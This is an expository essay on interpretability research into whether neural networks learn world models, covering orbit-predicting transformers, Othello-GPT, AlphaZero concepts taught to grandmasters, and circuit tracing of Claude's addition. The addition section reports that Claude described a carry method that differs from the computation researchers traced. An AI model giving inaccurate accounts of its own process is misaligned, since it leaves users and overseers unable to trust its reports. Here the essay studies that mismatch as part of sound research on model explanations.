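| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁m₂/r² |

The oracle's result shows that the search can find Newton's law when the predictions are good enough. Vafa and colleagues conclude from the other rows that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

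The details of the experiment support a weaker conclusion, that the predicted forces probably follow no simple law. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, so the differences between the formulas must come from the draw and the symbolic regression search. That search returns its best candidate even when no short formula fits well. The simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, the sine in the third formula runs through hundreds of thousands of cycles as m₁ varies. That looks more like the search fitting noise than a law the network uses.

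Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text included a lot of physics. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, with no hint that these values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. This suggests that a model can read about a law in training and still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers, though newer models may do better.

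### From the fine-tuned network back to the original

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the network that predicted forces badly was not the same network that had predicted orbits well. Vafa and colleagues allow for this in their definitions by treating a *foundation model*, a model trained once and then adapted to many tasks, as a learning algorithm that receives a dataset and returns a function. Their probe measures the inductive bias left by the first round of training, meaning the functions the model tends to return. This bias does not necessarily show which rule the original network follows when it predicts orbits.

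The network might, for example, predict orbits using Kepler's geometry and compute nothing useful for predicting forces. This is more plausible because the researchers computed the trajectories by solving Kepler's equation, which follows from Newton's laws but gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time without calculating a force. A search for forces would therefore find none even in a perfect copy of the program that produced the data. Alternatively, the network might calculate forces, but in a form that brief fine-tuning doesn't use.

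There is a further problem with the planet's own mass. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so

m₁a = Gm₁m₂/r², which gives a = Gm₂/r².

The planet's mass cancels, so a heavy planet follows the same path as a light one. The positions in the main simulation therefore contain almost no information about m₁, which is needed to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. A network could in principle use them to work out that system's masses, but only if it recognised the system when it appeared again.

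Their control experiment answers this better. They trained another transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, so that both bodies moved noticeably and their motion carried information about both masses. It still did badly on an easier version of the probe, and symbolic regression on its force predictions gave m₁/exp(r). The predictions were also poor in the test on our solar system, where the researchers had removed the effect of mass by rescaling the forces along each orbit.

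So the evidence supports the practical conclusion that this network, when adapted to a new problem in physics, can't be expected to extrapolate as Newton's law would. The claim that it relies on piecemeal heuristics is less secure, because the five formulas are weak evidence for it. Vafa and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe can test only a world model that somebody has proposed. A bad score is evidence against that model but doesn't identify the rule the network follows.

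### Two contexts, two theories

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers that starts out random, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' network, the best linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds.

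Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on them. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because each token still identifies its bin exactly and the network predicted positions very accurately. Its later layers may therefore recover the geometry in a way that a linear probe of the input does not detect. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could be stored nonlinearly.

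They measured how such a map forms in a smaller experiment with simple waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the share of the variation that the probe failed to explain was roughly

1 − R² = 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies this share by about 2.5, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.2 times as much data. With the original study's 7,000 bins, extra data helped less and less. Using fewer bins improved the map much more, though bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

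The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa and colleagues had found worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. To forecast many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as input, and small errors grow until the forecast has the planet falling into the star or flying off into space. Tokens limit the damage because every prediction has to land in one of the bins. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to handle imperfect input. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than tokens at every data size they tried.

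These changes alone did not produce a Newtonian network. What mattered then was the *context length*, the number of past positions the network can see. Newtonian mechanics needs only two, because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where the star's gravity gives it an acceleration of 1 towards the centre, and each time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0), so its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives its next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199). A Keplerian method would fit a circle to the past positions, calculate that the planet moves 0.2 radians per step, and move it another 0.2 radians along the circle, which also gives (0.980, 0.199). On an ordinary orbit, the two algorithms are almost impossible to tell apart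 by their answers.

Liu and colleagues therefore used linear probes to look for both sets of quantities. The Newtonian quantities are the size and direction of the force. The Keplerian quantities are the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that gives the ellipse's orientation and how stretched it is.

| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
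| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

In these simulations, the star's mass never changed, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. A high score for force is therefore less impressive than it would have been in the original study. The difference between the rows is better evidence, because both networks received the current position but only one represented the force so precisely. Still, probe scores alone do not prove that either network predicts orbits the way its label suggests.

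The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately over long periods. Fitting an ellipse to many points averages out their noise, whereas a step-by-step calculation carries each error into the next step. A developer who chose between the networks by their long-term predictions would therefore pick the one without Newton's law.

Liu and colleagues describe the short context as a minimal assumption that the future depends on the present state and not on a long history. The assumption is general, but they chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. Someone studying an unfamiliar system would have to guess the right length, and relying on forecasting errors would lead them to choose a longer one. Liu and colleagues also speculate that a Newtonian network would generalize better to situations unlike its training data.

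The researchers also acknowledge that their probes found force and ellipses because they knew to look for both, and that neither network yielded an equation. They suggest adding a second system that searches the activations for simple relationships and writes them down.

### Getting the equation out

Earlier researchers had extracted Newton's law from a neural network by building much of mechanics into it. They used a *graph network*, which treats objects as points and the relations between them as links. For each link, a small neural network computes a "message", and the graph network adds up the messages sent to each object. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) points out that this structure matches classical mechanics, where bodies exert forces on each other in pairs and the forces on each body add up.

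In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) fitted such a network to 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. Training adjusted the part that computes forces and estimated the bodies' masses. They then applied symbolic regression to the force part alone, which took far less computation than searching for a formula for the whole simulator. The resulting formula was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. A simulation that used this formula and the estimated masses closely matched the real trajectories.

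As Vafa and colleagues note, this network had Newton's laws of motion built into its design. It only had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance. That is still a discovery, but it required researchers to know which part of the network would compute the force. In a general-purpose transformer, nobody knows where to apply the search, or whether any part computes a force.

The approach can also find new formulas. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), an earlier study used it on a detailed simulation of dark matter and found one that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby cosmic structures. Physicists can test a formula, criticise it and try to derive it from theory, even if they don't yet know why it works.

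### Laws that work and that nobody understands

Physicists disagree about how much it would matter if they could not recover a law from a network that predicts accurately. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment in particle physics, and argue that scientists would not be satisfied with it. They take their standard of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. The orbit network's weights do not meet this standard, but Newton's law does, because anyone who knows it can see that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

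Mario Krenn ran into this problem when he and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational wave detectors. They got more than a dozen new designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than existing ones. The designs are fully written out rather than hidden in a network, and anyone can check them by calculation. But after half a year of analysis, the researchers still couldn't explain why they worked.

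Krenn expects more such cases soon and calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science", according to *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. In *A new kind of science*, Hansen and Succi worry that AI is turning science from a search for causes into a search for correlations.

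Other physicists are less troubled. The theorist David Sutherland told Malone, in *AI's black box problem*, that he considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. On this view, physicists can use a model they don't understand if its results hold up under repeated, independent tests. This standard is sensible for uses that people have tested. The orbit network would meet it for predicting positions, but no number of tests on positions would have revealed how badly it would predict forces.

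One hopeful approach is to design networks that are easier to turn into formulas. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which use only addition and learned functions of a single variable. Even multiplication fits this pattern, since

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

A researcher can plot each learned function and often replace it with a familiar one, such as a square or a sine, until the whole network becomes a formula. Halverson treats this as a way to generate conjectures for people to investigate.

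Krenn and Champion doubt that looking inside the machine is the best route to understanding, because a powerful system may use models too complex for human memory. People learn from one another by talking and doing exercises, without examining each other's neurons. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain new ideas, answer questions and set problems to check whether the student has understood. Krenn's own experience gives some grounds for hope. His group's algorithm, Theseus, represents quantum experiments as simplified graphs, and physicists can usually understand its solutions at once, whereas earlier computer-generated designs had taken weeks to understand.

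Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to teach chess grandmasters a chess program's ideas by having them practise on puzzles chosen to convey them. Newsroom America reports that science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and that scientists would probably not be satisfied with a skill they could not fully explain to their colleagues.

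## Board games: a known board in Othello and new ideas in chess

The puzzles that Been Kim's group gave to grandmasters came from a search for chess ideas that no player had. In most studies of networks, researchers look for a concept people already know, such as a force or a nesting rule, so they can label examples and train a probe to find it. Researchers looking for a concept that people lack have no labels and may not recognise it even after finding it. The first kind of search has been tried mostly with Othello, and the second with chess.

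### A board the network never saw

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records only the squares played, so finding the discs' current colours requires working out every change.

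In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists from games of random legal moves. The network was trained only to predict the next move and was never given a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

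They then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, mislabeled at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, mislabeled as few as 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on the untrained one.

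### What a good probe score shows

The list of moves determines the board. If the activations only preserve that list, a powerful enough probe could compute the board by replaying the game, and its score would not show what the network had computed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about the nonlinear probes. The poor results on the untrained network weaken the concern, but an untrained network may scramble the moves in a way that makes them harder to replay.

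In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

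| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the larger one does nearly as well on random labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations that make a word easy to identify also make its random label easy to learn, so selectivity depends partly on the network.

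Control tasks help to show whether the network or the probe computed a feature, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Li and colleagues did this by adjusting Othello-GPT's activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so this is good evidence that the network calculates legal moves from something like a board.

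### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% with the black and white labels.

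The gap makes sense because colour is a version of the XOR problem. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no weighted sum of those two facts can give the answer. A linear probe can still tell whether a square is empty. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognises the empty squares and guesses the colour of every disc would score about 75%. As with modular multiplication, a simple pattern had looked complicated because researchers described it in the wrong terms, in this case black and white instead of "mine" and "yours".

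The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors per position, while erasing a disc left 0.02.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing a probe's score with a *floor*, the score possible from simple inputs, and a *ceiling*, the best score possible from the full input. In Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. If the floor is about 75%, the score possible from knowing only which squares are empty, the "mine" and "yours" probe covers about 98% of the distance from floor to ceiling.

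The board is probably not the only thing the network uses. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. But editing the board in these positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same job, which would be another case of overdetermination.

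### A thousand local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined individual hidden units to find out how the network computes the board from the moves and the legal moves from the board, which probes and edits don't reveal. An Othello board has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. Each consists of a target square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own discs at the end. A corner square, for example, has 18 patterns, because the line can run in three directions and have six possible lengths in each.

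The researchers found 610 units that each became active almost exactly when one of a small group of these patterns was present. Units in three of the later layers covered 75.2% of all the patterns. Ablating pattern units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and had almost no effect on other moves. Ablating them in the last layer raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15%, so those units normally make legal moves less likely. The researchers think this helps the network spread its predictions evenly, since moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones.

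The network appears to reconstruct the board using rules that are often wrong. One rule, roughly, marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if a player has just taken A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. This is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network is probably a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains one short algorithm.

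Readers of the post disputed the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. Replaying a game takes up to 60 steps in order, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes many local checks, one after another, and if it ran them all at once, it might look like a bag of heuristics too. One commenter proposed asking whether a short description could generate the whole collection of heuristics.

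The single sentence that defines a legal move generates all 1,036 patterns, so the pattern units may be that definition written out case by case. But the A4 rule does not follow from the rules of Othello, and it fails on some legal boards. The case for heuristics is therefore stronger for the first half of the computation than for the second.

Later work has made this kind of analysis more systematic. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits a decision tree to each hidden unit, which expresses the unit's behaviour as a written condition on the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by the 58th move. This is consistent with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction. They could also detect illegal moves from how far the activations shifted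 between moves, with a score of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Using a sparse autoencoder raised the score to about 0.75.

### Enough of the board to move

Vafa and colleagues took networks that already predicted Othello moves and fine-tuned them to write out the whole board. The networks' boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on an incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

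Some mistakes about the board don't affect which moves are legal next. For example, if a row of four squares reads empty, yours, mine, mine, I can play on the empty square because your disc on the second square would be trapped between my new disc and the one on the third. The move would still be legal if the fourth disc were yours. Training a network to predict next moves therefore does little to correct a mistake about that disc at this point in the game, although the disc may matter later.

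This result does not necessarily conflict with the linear probe's 99.6% accuracy. If errors fell independently on the 64 squares, the chance of a perfect board would be 0.996⁶⁴, or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of boards would contain a mistake. The published results on wrong boards also come from fine-tuned Mamba models, which have a different architecture from Othello-GPT, so they do not show that Othello-GPT's own board is unreliable.

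The inductive bias probe results suggest that a network can represent the board in a usable form and still not build on it when it learns something new. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to games with the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the board a better starting point for other tasks, and it had lowered the score on the second measure.

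The choice of training games also matters. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, a study from 2024 found that a network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. The network also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The strong evidence for an internal board comes from a network trained on millions of random games, so it does not necessarily apply to one trained on skilled play.

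### From familiar chess ideas to unfamiliar ones

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many strong correspondences between its activations and human chess concepts. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found evidence that another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, looks ahead as human players do. Its network represents good moves several turns ahead, and in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Networks that play board games can therefore learn more than local pattern rules.

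Human concepts may cover only part of what such networks learn. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. The Othello studies suggest that the deeper layers might instead represent the same concepts in a form the probes miss, since a probe for black and white also did badly on a network that represented the board almost perfectly in other terms.

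Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts without starting from human labels. To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and picks one. The researchers compared the activations along the chosen continuation with those along rejected ones to find a *concept vector*. This is a list of weights, mostly zero, that gives a higher weighted sum of the activations at each step of the chosen continuation than in the rejected ones. Such a vector may represent the aim of the chosen continuation. As examples of the concept, they used other positions where the same vector separates good plans from bad ones.

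Many of these vectors will be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, which favours ideas learned late in training. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained this earlier version on some examples, tested it on others, and compared its progress with the progress made by training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

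The novelty filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than patterns from grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of all concepts passed both stages. The novelty score is limited because it compares the games using AlphaZero's own representations of them. A concept can pass because it is rare in human play, even if a strong player could easily explain it.

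### What four grandmasters learned

Four leading grandmasters each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles built from example positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
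| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, their scores rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

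It is also unclear what caused the gain. The researchers acknowledge that the players may have just learned to expect strange moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. The AI student had a comparison group that practised on random positions, which separated learning a concept from general improvement, but the grandmasters had no such group. A natural control would have been to show other players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions.

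The players never saw a name or description of any concept, and the method doesn't produce one. They commented on particular positions, calling some ideas "something new" and "not natural", and one solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". They could often say what a move achieved. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move his bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn advance weakened the black king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

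Explaining that move is different from stating the concept. The researchers describe the concept as using tactical threats to exploit weaknesses for long-term goals, but admit that this description may not capture it. They also say it is not immediately clear what the concept's examples have in common.

The grandmaster has gone through implicit selection, as defined for networks. He saw a handful of positions with the correct answers, and his play changed without anyone writing down a rule. He may have learned AlphaZero's concept, a narrower one, or a general habit of looking for quiet moves before attacking. His later score can't distinguish these unless the test includes positions where they recommend different moves, as in the parentheses experiment. The lesson may have passed on a skill without showing what rule underlies it, in either AlphaZero or the grandmaster.

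This copy has some advantages over the original. A grandmaster can give a reason for a move in terms that other players understand, and they can test it by removing the weak pawn and playing out the line. He may also recognise roughly where a plan leads without calculating every move, which is close to Krenn and Champion's standard of understanding, though they also require a theory. His reasons are written hypotheses about why a move works, open to the same objections as any other. They are mainly evidence about chess, and are evidence about AlphaZero only if somebody checks that the same considerations change its choice.

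## How a language model adds two numbers

Unlike the Othello and chess networks, which each did one task, a large language model does thousands with the same weights. To learn how it does one of them, researchers must first find the parts of the model involved. Two-digit addition is a convenient test case because the right answers are known and most people know a method for getting them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Their account is detailed, but most of it comes from a stand-in for the model that is easier to interpret.

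### A readable stand-in

Besides attention, a transformer has *MLP layers*, which process the information at each position using hidden units called *neurons*. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second system, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the MLP layers using a dictionary of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation pattern, a transcoder reproduces what a layer computes from that pattern. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. Replacing the model's neurons with these features gives the *replacement model*.

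The researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. The replacement model does not match the original exactly, so for each prompt they add *error nodes*, corrections that make up the difference but that nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed.

The researchers can then draw an *attribution graph* for the prompt. Its nodes are active features, and its links show how strongly each feature influenced other features and the output. The full graph is too large to read, so they remove the parts that contribute little and group related features by hand.

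The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on that model. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". The graph shows one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a more direct path that skips the state. The researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain unless it uses the state as an intermediate step.

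Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look, because the technique holds activations in the earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees certain effects that the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. Even those changes may require an unusually strong intervention. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their natural strength, so the effect may not reflect how the model ordinarily works.

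### Two paths to 95

The researchers gave Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a 100-by-100 grid. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same total lie on a diagonal. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", in either order, appears as a regular pattern of 200 dots.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

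| Path | First step | Middle step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | add something near 57 | something near 36 plus something near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | one number ends in 9 | a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer by itself, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 91 would still lead to 95, but one of 89 would lead to 85.

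The last-digit path relies on what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup-table features. Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits. It doesn't need to carry as people do on paper, because the first path estimates the whole sum, which already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

The two-path method and the school method can't be told apart by their correct answers, but their mistakes would differ. Someone who forgets to carry gets a result that is ten too low, and only when the last digits add up to ten or more. A poor estimate in the two-path method could make the result ten too high or ten too low on any sum. Enough wrong answers could therefore help to tell the methods apart, but a model that adds well makes few mistakes.

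The "6 + 9" feature was also active in text where no sum was written out. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period had started at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

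That result is better evidence than the graph alone, because the label "6 + 9" came from simple sums and correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers intervened in a quite different text. It also shows that the model did not just memorise answers to written sums. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work the question of how the model determines that a citation calls for addition, and which numbers to add.

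A sum may also be one step in a longer problem. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for "4 + 5" push the model towards answering 9. Other features respond to signs that a multiplication follows, and when these are active, the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

### The method Claude described

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced this conversation too, and found the same kinds of features and the same two paths as before at the point where Claude gave the answer 95.

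Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two abilities. It learned to explain addition by imitating the mostly human-written explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through weight adjustments that made correct answers more likely. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the calculation.

The model may have carried a 1 in some way that the graph missed, since a graph cannot include a feature that the dictionary lacks. The same paper reports that, when Claude writes rhyming verse, it often activates a feature for the rhyming word before starting the line. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, and could not tell whether the model had failed to plan the others or the dictionary had failed to capture the plan. For the sum, however, the two known paths can produce 95 without a carry,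 and Claude mentioned neither in its description, so its account was at best badly incomplete.

The account also describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it misdescribes how the model added them. One example can't establish how reliable self-reports are in general.

### What the graphs leave out

The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they call these cases a biased sample. They say that even in these cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

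Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph can show what information attention moved, but not why it moved that information rather than something else. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial step seemed to work by changing where the model attended, which the method could not show. Later work at Anthropic added some of these attention computations to the graphs, though many questions about them remain.

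Each graph also describes a single prompt, whereas a hypothesis covers every possible input. The grids of 10,000 sums show how a feature behaves on all two-digit pairs, but they do not show that the features always combine in the same way. A graph for 36 + 59 is therefore evidence about the model's rule for addition, but far from a full statement of it.

### Heuristics or a method

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied how several openly available models, including Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, do arithmetic. They examined individual neurons rather than learned features. A small set of neurons performed much of the computation, and many of these followed simple heuristics. One neuron might respond when a number falls in a certain range, and another when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron raises the probability of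 the answers that match its pattern, and the correct answer becomes the most probable because many neurons raise its probability at once.

To test this, the researchers disabled neurons whose heuristics applied to a given problem. This harmed the model's answer more than disabling other important neurons did. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Lin and colleagues used the same phrase for the Othello network.

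In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition differently in two of the same models, GPT-J and a version of Pythia. They found that the models place numbers on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, and combine them with a version of the Clock algorithm. The two descriptions may be of the same thing at different scales, though they sound incompatible. Position along the helix tracks a number's size and position around it can track the last digit, so a neuron that responds to part of the helix would look like a heuristic about a range or a remainder.

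Claude's two paths can be described as a bag of heuristics, since each feature is a rough rule of thumb or an entry in a table. They can also be described as one algorithm: estimate the sum, look up the last digit, and take the nearest number that fits. This short description covers all the features, and the method works for any two-digit pair if the estimates are good enough. Whether we call it an algorithm matters less than whether the description predicts the model's mistakes. A patchwork of separate rules should fail more irregularly than one general method.

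### The dictionary is a choice

An attribution graph depends on its dictionary of features, and more than one dictionary can fit the evidence. Suppose an activation pattern consists of two numbers. French text adds (1, 0) and legal text adds (0, 1), so a French contract produces (1, 1). A dictionary with the entries "French" and "law" describes the contract with two features, while one that also contains "French law", or (1, 1), needs only one. Both reproduce the pattern exactly, but dictionary training favours descriptions with few active features, so it favours the extra entry if there is room for it. The network might still process the language and the topic separately. In the addition graph, a larger dictionary might have split "the sum is near 92" into several narrower features.

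To measure how much the dictionary depends on chance, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same model and changed only the random seed. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Some designs were more stable than others. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. The 30% figure may not hold for Anthropic's transcoder, but the transcoder is also a learned dictionary with a random starting point.

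Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and obtained features that scored about as well as those from trained transformers on common measures of interpretability. They suggest that random layers may largely preserve structure already in the text, or may amplify or even create it. Some features of trained models clearly did reflect learned computation, but they could not be distinguished by the usual average scores. As with the dead salmon, a plausible label is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned. The swap that changed 1995 to 1998 is stronger evidence because it produced a specific and correct change in the output.

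A dictionary also loses information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers had tended to report the drop in a way that made it look small. A rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because error gets harder to reduce as it falls. Newer dictionaries may do better, and error nodes repair the output for a given prompt, but what those nodes contain remains unexplained.

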